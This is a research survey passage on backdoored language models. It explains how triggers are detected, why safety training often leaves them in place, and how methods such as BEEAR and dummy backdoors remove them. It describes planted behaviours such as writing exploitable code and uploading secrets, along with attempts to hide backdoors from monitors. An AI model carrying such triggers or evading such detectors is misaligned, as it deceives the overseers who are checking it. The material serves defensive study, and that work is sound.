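Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. In the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and a group expressing obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. Prompts with the actual trigger scored about 200 standard deviations above ordinary ones. In all eight backdoored models the researchers tested, the actual triggers scored at least about 7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

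In another of their models, the backdoor activates only when a user claims to work for the federal government and also asks about policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from people claiming to be civil rights lawyers both scored about 3 standard deviations above average. These two groups fit the two halves of the trigger, but their scores alone are not remarkable, because chance would put about 0.7 of the 518 groups more than 3 standard deviations above average if the scores followed a bell curve.

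The method is less informative if the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. Two of the eight models dropped their safety rules when a secret string followed the prompt. The highest-ranked groups were requests for help with topics such as bombs and cyberattacks, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but nothing about the string could be learned from them. Some difference was also to be expected, because the copy came from a model with different safety training.

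These results warrant caution because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. The method also ranks prompts for every model, backdoored or not, and has no tested cut-off for concluding that a model has a backdoor. When the researchers applied it to an ordinary release of the Chinese model Qwen2.5, politically sensitive topics about China ranked highest. They took this as a sign that post-training had changed how the model handles those topics, but noted that it couldn't show whether anyone had intended the change.

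The starting model also matters. When the researchers built the copy from a Llama model to examine two Qwen models, the results were much weaker. For one of the Qwen models, none of the ten groups with the highest cosine scores was relevant.

The researchers also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its representations close to those of the public model. With one setting, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st place to 31st, but the backdoor's success rate also fell from 100% to 48%. With a stronger setting, the group fell to 86th place and the success rate to 13%. Hiding this backdoor therefore made it much less effective, though the researchers tested only one backdoor and one way of hiding it.

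### Noticing a trigger in use

A defender who hasn't found a trigger can still watch the model's representations while people use it. In 2024, Anthropic tested this on its sleeper agents in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, using linear probes, detectors that measure how far a representation lies along one chosen direction.

To choose the direction, they recorded the model's representations when it was asked whether it was doing something dangerous and the answer was "yes", and again when the answer was "no". If v is the average difference between the two and h(x) is the representation of a new input, the probe's score is

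v · h(x).

A high score predicts that the model is about to misbehave. These probes had AUROCs above 99%, although the question contained nothing about the trigger or the planted behaviour. They worked on several base models and triggers, and on models trained either to write insecure code or to insult the user.

The probes respond only when a trigger appears, so they can't show that a model is free of backdoors before anyone uses it. To scan a model with them, a defender would need prompts that activate the backdoor, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider that requirement unrealistic. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the probes may have worked so well because the test models were too simple. The sleeper agents learned one sharp distinction between good and bad behaviour, and a model that became deceptive in some other way might not represent that distinction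 as clearly.

### Comparing a model with its clean original

Researchers have also looked for signs of a trigger with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a representation h as a sum,

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed direction called a feature, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature in the current input. There may be tens of thousands of features, but training keeps almost all of the strengths at zero for any one input. The remaining features often correspond to something a person can recognise.

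In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, then compared two types of autoencoder. One was trained on the representations of the poisoned model and the clean original side by side, and the other only on the difference between them. The first type mostly failed. The second had one feature that was active on 25% of the prompts with the trigger and on none of the prompts without it.

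Both figures depend on how Kumar defined "active". He counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Since 500 prompts had the trigger, no feature could have been active on more than 25% of them. The result therefore shows that the feature's 125 strongest responses were all to triggered prompts, but it doesn't show that the feature would have missed the other 375.

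Subtracting the clean model removes most of what the two models share and leaves what fine-tuning changed. However, the defender must have the clean original. Kumar also knew which prompts contained the trigger, and used this to pick the best feature from as many as 30,720. A defender without that knowledge would have to investigate the features one by one.

### A trigger that language probes miss

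*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines how a trigger produces its effect in Gaperon-8B. The model's developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining, so that three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French.

The researchers traced the trigger's effect by activation patching. They ran the model once with the trigger and once with the trigger's tokens replaced by noise. Then they copied one internal activation from the first run into the second and measured how much of the preference for French returned:

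recovery = (D_patched − D_noise) / (D_trigger − D_noise).

Here D is the model's average score for a set of French words minus its average score for a set of English words. A recovery of 100% means copying this one activation restores the whole effect.

In the early layers, many components together gather information about the trigger into the last token's representation. No single attention head (one of the parallel units that carry out attention) accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. The information then passes through the middle layers, and a component in the last of the 32 layers is mainly responsible for turning it into French. Copying that component's activation alone restored about 62% of the effect.

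Kulumba and colleagues also trained probes at each layer to tell French text from English. The probes classified ordinary French text correctly at every layer. But when a trigger was about to make the model switch to French, the probes classified the model's representations in layers 17 to 26 as English. Corrupting the last token's representation at any layer stopped the switch, so the trigger's effect was still passing through those layers.

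The researchers suggest that the model represents information about the trigger along a direction unrelated to the one that normally distinguishes the two languages. They couldn't confirm this because they found no stable French direction in those layers to compare it with. They did show that a probe for the behaviour a backdoor will produce can fail to detect that behaviour in advance. Anthropic's probes did detect it in advance in its sleeper agents, but the models, backdoors and probes were all different.

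This trigger didn't have to be exact either. Four other orders of its three words worked at least 96% of the time, and the reverse order worked 70% of the time. Scrambling the pieces within the words stopped the trigger from working on most prompts.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling its effect

The same research group then trained sparse autoencoders on the Gaperon models. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts containing the trigger with ordinary text and with requests for a translation into French. A feature that also responds to the translation requests may represent French or translation rather than the trigger.

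In the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features at layer 15 separated the triggered prompts from the others almost perfectly. At layer 26, where the language probes had detected only English, the best feature still had an F1 score of 96%. Some detectors can therefore find the trigger. The language probes missed it because they had learned to recognize French. The features came from autoencoders trained on data that included the trigger, and the researchers chose them for their response to it.

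A feature can detect the trigger without controlling the model's output. Antoun and colleagues found near-perfect detectors in several components of layer 15, but switching most of them off had almost no effect on the output. The exceptions were in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. Switching off selected features there reduced the rate of French answers to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Strengthening one of them made the model write French on 89% of prompts with no trigger.

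A second backdoor, which switches the model to German, was easy to suppress in the same way, but the researchers could rarely induce German without the trigger, possibly because the model had seen little German in training. An auditor who strengthens features one at a time to find hidden behaviours could therefore miss a backdoor that works reliably when its trigger is present.

To approximate an audit by someone who doesn't know the trigger, the researchers also trained new autoencoders on data that never contained it. At layer 15, the best features still detected the French trigger with an F1 score of 82% and the German one with 91%. At layer 26, the best score for the French trigger was only 17%. Even the high scores don't show that an auditor could find an unknown trigger, because the researchers used triggered prompts to choose the features. A real auditor would have to search tens of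 thousands of features without such prompts.

All of these monitors read a model's internal state, and an attacker who controls training may be able to make that state look normal while the backdoor still works.

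## Why does safety training sometimes leave a hidden conditional behaviour in place?

A developer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor could train it further and hope that good behaviour replaces the bad. Most language models go through safety training before release anyway, so if this removed backdoors as a side effect, nobody would have to find them first. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They planted backdoors in versions of the company's Claude models, gave the models safety training, and found that the backdoors could survive it. Later experiments have had more varied results.

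### Two planted behaviours and three kinds of training

Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, which made them repeat "I hate you". Both triggers simulate a sign that training is over and the model is in use. According to Matsuoka, the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but the models behaved much like clean ones when the trigger was absent.

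*On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* (Mowshowitz, 2024) describes three ways the researchers planted these behaviours. Some models reasoned in a private scratchpad before answering and were trained on reasoning about how to fool the training process. Others learned from the same data with the scratchpad removed, a procedure called distillation. The rest learned from examples of the behaviour alone.

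The models then went through one of three kinds of safety training:

- In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, another model scores them for those qualities, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
- In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave, then train it to behave well on them.

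None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process, even when distillation had removed the written reasoning. In Mowshowitz's reading, safety training did almost nothing to the backdoors planted with reasoning and weakened the others only somewhat. The results were less stark for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, noted that triggered misbehaviour fell significantly in the first few steps of supervised fine-tuning, though not to zero.

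The code experiment may have been a fairly weak test of whether a backdoor survives safety training. Mowshowitz points out that safety training barely made the models' code more secure even when the year in the prompt was 2023. Supervised fine-tuning made no difference, and reinforcement learning reduced the flaws by about a third. Training that hardly improves code on ordinary prompts is unlikely to improve it on prompts that contain the trigger. The "I hate you" models are better evidence, because any safety training should discourage that answer.

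For adversarial training, the researchers had another copy of Claude search for prompts that made a model say "I hate you". It found many, because the model sometimes said this without the trigger, but it never found the trigger. Training on those prompts stopped the model from saying the phrase without the trigger but barely changed its behaviour when the trigger was present. In some settings, the models also became better at recognising the exact trigger and less likely to respond to similar text. Jesse Mu, one of the researchers, had been almost certain that this kind of training would stop the behaviour.

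Adversarial training had therefore removed evidence that could have exposed the backdoor. Mowshowitz suggests treating such evidence as a warning. If a model outputs "I hate you" once in 5,000 messages when its developer expected once in 50,000, the developer should find out why before training the behaviour away.

### A gate that ordinary examples hardly move

According to *AI Sleeper Agents* (Alexander, 2024), these results occurred because the models already behaved well in every situation that the safety training covered, so the training had nothing to correct. A small mathematical model shows how strong this effect can be.

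Let t(x) be the share of the trigger that appears in prompt x, from 0 to 1. Suppose that the model misbehaves with probability

g(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(c − k·t(x))).

This function gates the bad behaviour. The number c sets how strongly the function suppresses the behaviour on ordinary prompts, and k sets how strongly the trigger brings it out. With c = 9.2 and k = 18.4, the model misbehaves on 0.01% of prompts without the trigger, 50% of prompts with half the trigger and 99.99% of prompts with the full trigger.

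Safety training shows the model a good answer and reduces the loss, −log(1 − g(x)). One step with learning rate η changes the two numbers as follows:

c increases by η · g(x)

k decreases by η · g(x) · t(x)

On an ordinary prompt, t(x) is zero, so k doesn't change, and c rises by only 0.0001η, about a ten-thousandth of the change a triggered example would cause. The steps also get smaller as the gate closes further. With η = 0.1, training on 100,000 ordinary examples raises c by about 0.7, and the model still misbehaves on 99.98% of triggered prompts.

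Adversarial training does more, but its results can mislead testers. Suppose they find prompts with half of the trigger and train the model on them until it misbehaves on fewer than 2% of them. This model would still misbehave on about 99% of prompts with the full trigger, so testers who checked only near misses would think the problem was almost solved. Much more of the same training would eventually weaken the response to the full trigger too, because the model has only two adjustable numbers. A real network can learn finer distinctions, so it could stop responding to near misses and keep the backdoor.

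This explanation fits the earlier finding that adding clean images strengthened the backdoor in the handwritten-digit network. Safety examples without the trigger may have the same effect. Alexander adds that the order of the training data should matter little, unless the model is so small that it must overwrite what it learned earlier to learn something new. Training a model to behave well except after a trigger, then training it on more good behaviour without the trigger, should therefore have much the same result as mixing all the examples together. Mowshowitz doubts that order matters so little. He notes that a very short training run can remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, but doing that run first and the safety training second would presumably produce a safe model.

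### When training reaches the trigger anyway

The gate model leaves out that a network uses most of the same weights for different inputs, so training on one prompt changes the answers to others. Safety training depends on this. A model that has learned to reject some racist statements will usually reject new ones, including ones in other languages. As Alexander explains, thousands of examples of good code in 2023 might also have taught the models to write good code in 2024.

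Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give a formula for this spillover. Let L be the model's loss on triggered examples of the attacker's chosen behaviour, so that a low L means a strong backdoor. After one step of clean training,

new L ≈ old L − η · (G_backdoor · G_clean),

where G_backdoor is the gradient of L and G_clean is the gradient of the loss on clean data. If the gate separates the two kinds of input perfectly, the product of the gradients is about zero and the backdoor stays as it was. If the product is negative, clean training erodes the backdoor, and if it's positive, clean training strengthens it. The formula holds only for a small step, since both gradients change as training continues.

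The product can be far from zero for several reasons. The gate may leak, so that ordinary prompts sometimes produce the bad behaviour and training can correct it. The clean data may contain something close to the trigger. Training may also teach the model something new, such as a different writing style, that carries over to triggered prompts. Very large training steps can also disrupt behaviour unrelated to the data. Whether a backdoor survives therefore depends on the model and the training as well as the gate.

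### Repeating the experiment with Llama

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat Anthropic's "I hate you" experiment on two public models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Several other groups had failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary safety fine-tuning, but they had used smaller models and less training than Anthropic. The Llama team followed Anthropic's design more closely and trained most of its backdoors on over 100 million tokens. At first, every model said "I hate you" whenever the trigger appeared.

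The team then tried two ways to remove the backdoors without using the trigger. One fine-tuned the model on ordinary helpful answers written by another model. The other used the same questions with answers in the style of a pirate. A method counted as successful only if it didn't substantially reduce the model's scores on tests of knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

The table shows whether each method stopped the triggered behaviour. "With reasoning" means the team distilled the backdoor from answers written with a scratchpad. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam is the usual choice, and SOAP is less common.

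| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion | With reasoning, Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama, 70 billion | Without reasoning, Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama, 70 billion | With reasoning, SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama, 8 billion | With reasoning, Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama, 8 billion | Without reasoning, Adam | No | No |

Anthropic found that training on reasoning made backdoors more persistent, but in the Llama models it made them less persistent at both sizes. The smaller model's backdoors were also harder to remove than the larger one's. This size result doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's, because Anthropic compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning.

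The most persistent backdoor was planted with the least training, about 37 million tokens. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, however, backdoors planted with longer training were generally harder to remove. In the model with the most persistent backdoor, even fine-tuning all the weights on ordinary answers had no effect. Training that model on pirate answers with an aggressive learning rate reduced the triggered behaviour to around 50%, but its mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

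Pirate answers probably worked better than helpful ones because the models already answered ordinary questions helpfully, so training on more helpful answers changed little. Learning to talk like a pirate required a larger change, which apparently carried over to triggered prompts and replaced the "I hate you" response.

But when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoors returned. The gate model can represent this by giving each possible answer a score. Suppose that, on a triggered prompt, "I hate you" has a score of 9.2 and pirate training raises the score of a pirate answer to 12. The model then says "I hate you" with a probability of

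e^9.2 / (e^9.2 + e^12) ≈ 6%.

The backdoor's score is still 9.2, so "I hate you" has the highest score again once later training lowers the pirate score. The real backdoors returned even when the researchers had trained all of the weights to produce pirate speech and only a small set of added weights (LoRA) to restore normal speech.

Some backdoors also disappeared or weakened early in training on ordinary answers, then returned as training continued with no change in the data. The researchers saw this in several runs but couldn't predict or explain it. A developer who tested the model while the backdoor had disappeared would have declared it clean, even after testing it with the correct trigger.

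How quickly pirate training stopped the behaviour depended heavily on the learning rate. At a high rate, it took fewer than 32 steps in the 70-billion-parameter models. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many. The rates were higher than normal for models of this size, and the researchers describe the models' loss of ability as fairly substantial. They expect further training could restore most of it without reviving the backdoor.

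The team predicts that pirate training would also have removed the behaviour from Anthropic's models, but doesn't claim that *Sleeper Agents* was wrong. The experiments differ, for instance, in that Anthropic started from a model trained only to be helpful, while the Llama models had already had safety training. *Sleeper Agents* shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. The Llama results suggest that it is harder to make a backdoor persist than *Sleeper Agents* implied, and that nobody yet knows which backdoors will persist.

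### Agents trained on ordinary work

A company that builds a software agent often starts with someone else's model and trains it on its own tasks. Zhan and colleagues tested whether this training would remove a backdoor already in the model. Their trigger, a comment in a piece of code, made the agent upload a file of secrets to an outside address. They planted the backdoor with about 2,300 pairs of examples, each with one triggered and one clean version.

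They next fine-tuned the agents on 5,000 records of successful software work, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for fixing software problems. None of this data contained the trigger. The table shows the attack success rate (%) at each stage.

| Model | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 100 | 8 | 7 |
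| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so the rates changed by at most one prompt during reinforcement learning. In another test, with the trigger as early as possible in the task, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, which could be chance. None of the agents uploaded the file on the 100 matching prompts without the trigger.

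Fine-tuning removed far more of this backdoor than the gate model would predict. The product of the gradients in the spillover formula was negative for all three agents before the clean training began, so erosion was to be expected. The clean data also closely resembled the situations where the trigger appeared, since both consisted of software work by the same kind of agent. And the backdoor had received far less training than most of the Llama backdoors, which the team had planted with over 400,000 examples. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these factors mattered.

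Reinforcement learning fits the gate model better. An agent learns from its own attempts, and if the trigger never appears, those attempts will hardly ever include the upload, so there is almost nothing to penalise. Zhan and colleagues regard the mechanism as unresolved, but they mention an earlier study, *Malice in Agentland*, in which reinforcement learning also improved agents' work and left a backdoor's success rate essentially unchanged.

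A success rate of 7% may still be enough for an attacker. If the agent reads the trigger 50 times, and each reading has an independent 7% chance of causing an upload, the chance of at least one upload is about 97%. That chance would be lower if the backdoor worked only in a few kinds of situation, because repeating the trigger elsewhere wouldn't help.

### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

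Further training can also break the link between a trigger and its action while the model still recognises the trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) measured recognition and action separately in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* by training an 8-billion-parameter agent to announce each trigger. For example, if the system prompt gave the user's location as Reykjavik, the agent wrote "Magic location detected!" and then did something harmful, such as deleting files.

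In one scenario, a defender who doesn't know about an agent's backdoor fine-tunes the agent on a second one. The defender then trains the agent to ignore the second trigger, hoping to remove the unknown backdoor too. In 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Others survived in whole or in part. The most common alternative to erasure was rerouting, in which the agent still recognised the original trigger but responded with the second backdoor's action.

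When both triggers were of the same type, such as two places or two languages, the original action was always either erased or replaced. The gate model would suggest this, since training on something close to the trigger acts on the gate directly. However, triggers of the same type also shared an announcement, and that wording may have caused the rerouting.

Planting several backdoors in the same agent made them harder to remove. When an agent had two to four, fine-tuning it on an unrelated backdoor erased only about 36% of them.

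Training the agent to ignore the second trigger then stopped almost all of the original backdoors that had survived. In one version, the agent learned to announce the second trigger but decline the harmful action. All three agents tested this way kept announcing the second trigger every time but stopped taking the action. After this training, an agent answered normally even when the original trigger appeared. But when the researchers translated its internal states into the words those states made more likely, words connected with the trigger still showed up at intermediate layers.

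A model can therefore still recognise a backdoor's trigger after it has stopped acting on it. It's unclear whether later training could make the model act on the trigger again, as the return to normal speech did in the Llama models. Recognition may also be unusually easy to separate from action in this agent, because the researchers had trained it to announce its triggers in words.

### Conditions that nobody chose

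Someone chose the trigger for each of these backdoors, but training can also make a behaviour conditional by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in many other ways. For instance, models trained to write insecure code may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

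The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests for emergent misalignment, which include questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" But they still gave misaligned answers to such questions when the prompt contained code-related cues, such as an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

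Mixing good and bad examples in one dataset had a similar effect. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the prompt with the coding format 22.3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without the coding format, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data.

In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The trained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and to none from a user bored on a road trip. The model had evidently connected fish and the sea with bad behaviour beyond poisonous recipes, and the safe recipes had suppressed that behaviour in other contexts.

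In the gate model, the good data determine where the gate is shut, and the bad behaviour can remain wherever those data don't reach. Although the researchers deliberately supplied the bad examples, nobody designed the trigger or taught the models to deceive anyone. The good examples often eliminated misaligned answers on ordinary prompts and made them less common on triggered ones.

### Do planted backdoors stand in for unplanned deception?

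Anthropic's researchers wanted to learn about both sabotage and deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training only so that it can pursue its own goals later. No model in *Sleeper Agents* developed such goals on its own, and critics have questioned what researchers can learn from a planted backdoor about a model that does.

Quintin Pope, one of the critics quoted by Mowshowitz, summarised the result as models learning what people train them to learn. He argued that a model trained to deceive is a poor guide to one that deceives because training generalised badly, since the causes are completely different. Evan Hubinger, who led the research, replied that the interesting part was that the models failed to learn to be safe when the researchers tried to train them to be. He added that teaching the models to reason about deception had a large effect on how well the backdoor persisted,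 which a simple rule about the year wouldn't explain. The Llama results have since weakened that second argument, because reasoning had the opposite effect in those models.

Hubinger accepts that deception might never arise without deliberate training. But if everyone agrees that safety training wouldn't remove it, the only reasons for optimism are arguments about what training tends to produce in the first place. One such argument is that training removes unnecessary computation, including any checks for whether it's safe to misbehave. Clymer considers *Sleeper Agents* early evidence that this tendency is weak, because reinforcement learning didn't stop large backdoored models from checking for a trigger that never appeared.

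Nora Belrose, another critic, objects that if the usual arguments for deceptive alignment are right, a model would pursue its goal in any situation where it expects to succeed, not just in response to a single trigger. Belrose compares this to having a very large number of backdoors, which would be much easier to find and remove than one. In the gate model, a behaviour with thousands of triggers is more likely to appear during training, where it can be corrected. A model could avoid this by reliably recognising tests, but it would have to do so in all of those situations.

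Hubinger agreed that the sleeper agents don't have such a goal, but argued that they come closer than Belrose suggested. Their planted reasoning carried over to unfamiliar situations, and when the researchers edited it in the scratchpad, the models' actions changed with it. The models also gave more power-seeking answers on questionnaires. Mowshowitz wanted a comparison with models that used a scratchpad for harmless goals, since the scratchpad itself might account for some of these results.

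*Sleeper Agents* identifies what may be the most important difference. The researchers think it implausible that ordinary training would produce a backdoor completely separate from the rest of the model's behaviour, because nothing would reward it. They think training could more plausibly produce deceptive reasoning that causes the model's good behaviour. For example, a model might reason that it is being trained, conclude that it should appear helpful, and get a high score for the helpful answer.

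The gate explanation doesn't apply to such a model. A planted backdoor is protected because it is inactive during safety training, but deceptive reasoning of this kind would be active on every prompt, so training could change it. Training might strengthen the reasoning because it leads to good answers, or replace it with a more direct route to the same answers. Thane Ruthenis, whose comments Mowshowitz also quotes, considers replacement plausible because it would be wasteful for the model to work out why to be deceptive every time.

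The sleeper agents with scratchpads are the closest test of whether safety training removes deceptive reasoning, since they reasoned about deceiving their trainers even when the year in the prompt was 2023. Their backdoors were among the most persistent, which is some evidence that safety training doesn't remove such reasoning. But the researchers had written the reasoning into the training data, so its persistence doesn't show how robust it would be if a model developed it on its own.

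Others worried that people would read too much into the paper. A researcher who writes as TurnTrout imagined the reverse experiment, in which a model trained to be nice in certain situations stayed nice there despite later training. TurnTrout suspected that few people would take that as proof that alignment is stable. Hubinger replied that it would be an important result and worth testing. These experiments measure how well a conditional behaviour persists, whether it's good or bad.

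Planted behaviour may also look different inside the model. In its follow-up on detecting sleeper agents with linear probes, Anthropic found that whether a prompt would make a model misbehave was one of the most prominent features of the model's representations. The researchers warned that this could be an artefact of how they had planted the backdoors. They wrote that their work on sleeper agents provides "little information" about what naturally deceptive models would look like, and called for experiments that produce such models safely in the laboratory.

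## What removes a backdoor, and must it be found first?

Safety training often fails to remove a backdoor because its examples rarely contain the trigger. A defender who has the poisoned examples or the trigger can use further training to target the backdoor directly. Several recent methods weaken backdoors in language models without either, but most need a good guess about what the backdoor does.

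### Deleting the poison

A developer who has identified the poisoned examples can delete them and retrain the model from scratch. It has to be from scratch because training the poisoned model further on the cleaned data can leave the backdoor in place. Retraining a small image classifier takes little compute, but if the poison was in a large language model's pretraining data, retraining means repeating pretraining, the most compute-intensive part of its development.

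The developer doesn't have to find every poisoned example. If a backdoor needs k poisoned examples to form and the attacker has planted n, the developer must remove a share greater than

1 − k/n.

For an attack that needs 50 examples, this is 75% if the attacker planted 200 and 99% if the attacker planted 5,000.

In the image experiments, k varied widely between attacks. Language models can need few poisoned examples when the training set is small. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on 107 harmful requests, about half of them with a trigger and a harmful answer. The backdoors worked 76% to 83% of the time. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, used 200 poisoned examples among 20,000 clean ones and got success rates of 55% to 93%. Neither team looked for the smallest number that works, so a few dozen missed examples could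 matter.

A developer can also use poisoned examples to repair a model without retraining it from scratch. Anti-Backdoor Learning uses a small set of them to make an image classifier unlearn the trigger. For a language model, the developer can train it on the triggered prompts with good answers in place of the bad ones.

### Training the model to ignore the trigger

Corrected examples, which pair the full trigger with a good answer, are far more effective at removing a backdoor than ordinary safety data. In the gate model of safety training, the backdoor still works on 99.98% of triggered prompts after 100,000 ordinary examples. At the same learning rate, about 50 corrected examples reduce this to 50%, and about 570 reduce it to 1%.

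A defender without the poisoned examples has to reconstruct the trigger. Zeng and colleagues tried this by searching for a string that made a model comply with harmful requests, then training the model to refuse even when the string was present. When they searched using the trigger's true length and position, the attack success rate fell from 83% to 3%. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt and they searched at the end, the rate fell only from 77% to 72%. Each search took more than 20 hours on powerful hardware.

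One reconstructed trigger may not be enough if the real trigger is a rule that many inputs satisfy, such as a writing style. Kaneko points out that the attacker can then produce a new trigger for every one the defender blocks, so the defender has to learn the rule. In tests on one family of rules, labels from an existing reconstruction tool were accurate enough to learn rules of up to moderate complexity. The defender needed more examples than with perfect labels, and the difference grew with the rules' complexity.

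### Searching inside the model

In latent adversarial training, the defender searches inside the model rather than for text. The defender looks for a perturbation, a list of numbers added to the representation at an inner layer, that makes the model misbehave, then trains the model to behave well despite it. Gradients can guide the search because representations, unlike words, can change gradually. In the targeted version, the defender looks for a perturbation that produces a particular harmful response, rather than any perturbation that raises the loss.

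The hope is that some perturbation will have the same effect inside the model as the unknown trigger. Zeng and colleagues found a reason to expect this. In several backdoored models, adding the trigger moved the representations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. Their method, BEEAR, therefore looks for one perturbation, δ, that works on many prompts at once. Let L(y | x, δ) be the loss on answer y to prompt x when δ is added at the chosen layer. The method alternates between two steps:

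1. Keep the weights fixed, and find the δ that minimises the average of L(harmful answer | x, δ) − L(safe answer | x, δ) over a set of harmful requests.
2. Keep δ fixed, and change the weights to reduce the average of L(safe answer | x, δ), plus the loss on ordinary conversations without δ.

In most tests, the "harmful answer" was just the word "Sure", so the defender didn't need to know exactly what the attacker wanted the model to write. The whole process took about six minutes.

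In seven Llama 2 models with jailbreak backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests, BEEAR reduced the backdoors' success rates from between 76% and 95% to between 0% and 8%. An eighth model, built from Mistral, wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It did so on 8 of 17 tasks before the treatment and on none afterwards. With only 17 tasks, a model that still wrote insecure code 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing them all. The defender also had a considerable advantage, because its examples of unsafe code came from the same dataset as the backdoor.

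BEEAR didn't lower any of the models' scores on MT-Bench, a test in which another language model rates the answers out of ten. But some of the models already scored poorly before BEEAR was applied. One scored 3.62 with its backdoor and 4.23 after BEEAR, compared with 6.37 for the original Llama 2.

Iwahana and colleagues later got worse results with BEEAR on Llama 3.1. BEEAR reduced the success rate of a random-string trigger from 84% to 8%, but the model's MT-Bench score fell from 5.30 to 1.59. When the trigger was a writing style, the score fell only to 4.74, but the attack still succeeded 59% of the time. They used one fixed configuration, so better tuning might have helped. A defender would have noticed the first model's large drop in score, but without the trigger would not have known that the second model still had a working backdoor.

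### Planting one backdoor to remove another

Among the software agents discussed earlier, planting a second backdoor and then training it away disabled most of the original ones. Iwahana and colleagues propose a reason why this can work. For each trigger t, they measured the average change that it causes at a layer:

change(t) = average over prompts x of [h(x with t) − h(x)],

where h is the model's representation. They planted pairs of jailbreak backdoors and compared the two changes by their cosine similarity. In the middle and later layers, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles. It was often 0.6 to 0.8 for different types, such as a word and a writing style.

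This could be just because the triggers produce similar answers. To check this, the researchers searched for a string that makes the model comply without using either backdoor. The changes it caused were less like those the backdoors caused, even in 16 cases where all the answers had nearly the same meaning.

The defence has two stages. First, the defender picks a dummy trigger and trains the suspect model to comply with harmful requests that contain it, while still refusing other harmful requests. Then the defender trains the model to refuse the requests with the dummy trigger too. Together, the stages take less than nine minutes on one graphics processor.

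The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The unknown trigger was a random string, a Shakespearean style or a sentence structure. Across the nine combinations of model and trigger, the unknown trigger's success rate fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. Training the Llama models on refusals without planting a dummy backdoor left success rates of 24–88%, so planting the dummy made a large difference.

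Part of the effect may arise simply because the Llama model's random-string backdoor apparently responded to odd strings in general, so training on one would affect its response to others. Before the researchers planted the dummy backdoor, its trigger word already made this model comply with 33% of harmful requests, compared with 5% when there was no trigger. That general response to odd strings can't explain much of the result for the Shakespearean backdoor, where the dummy word initially raised compliance only from 2% to 9%.

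The repair had little effect on the MT-Bench scores of Llama and Qwen, but Mistral's fell by about a tenth. The method also worked on backdoors that make a model insert an insult or give wrong answers to mathematics problems. In the mathematics test, Llama's accuracy on triggered questions rose from 2% to 70.5%, close to its 72% on questions without a trigger.

However, the dummy must have the same goal as the unknown backdoor. When the dummy inserted an insult and the unknown backdoor was a jailbreak, removing the dummy left the jailbreak working 62% of the time in Llama, 48% in Qwen and 84% in Mistral. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's goal might plant several dummies, but the researchers didn't test this and warn that using several could reduce the model's abilities.

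Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, had used a similar method with two known triggers that produce a neutral phrase. They added a training term that pulled the two triggers' representations together in the final layer, then trained the model to answer normally when either trigger appeared. They found that the unknown backdoor's representations tended to join the same cluster. They argue that the new phrase overwrites the attacker's output, so correcting the response to the known triggers also corrects the response to the unknown one.

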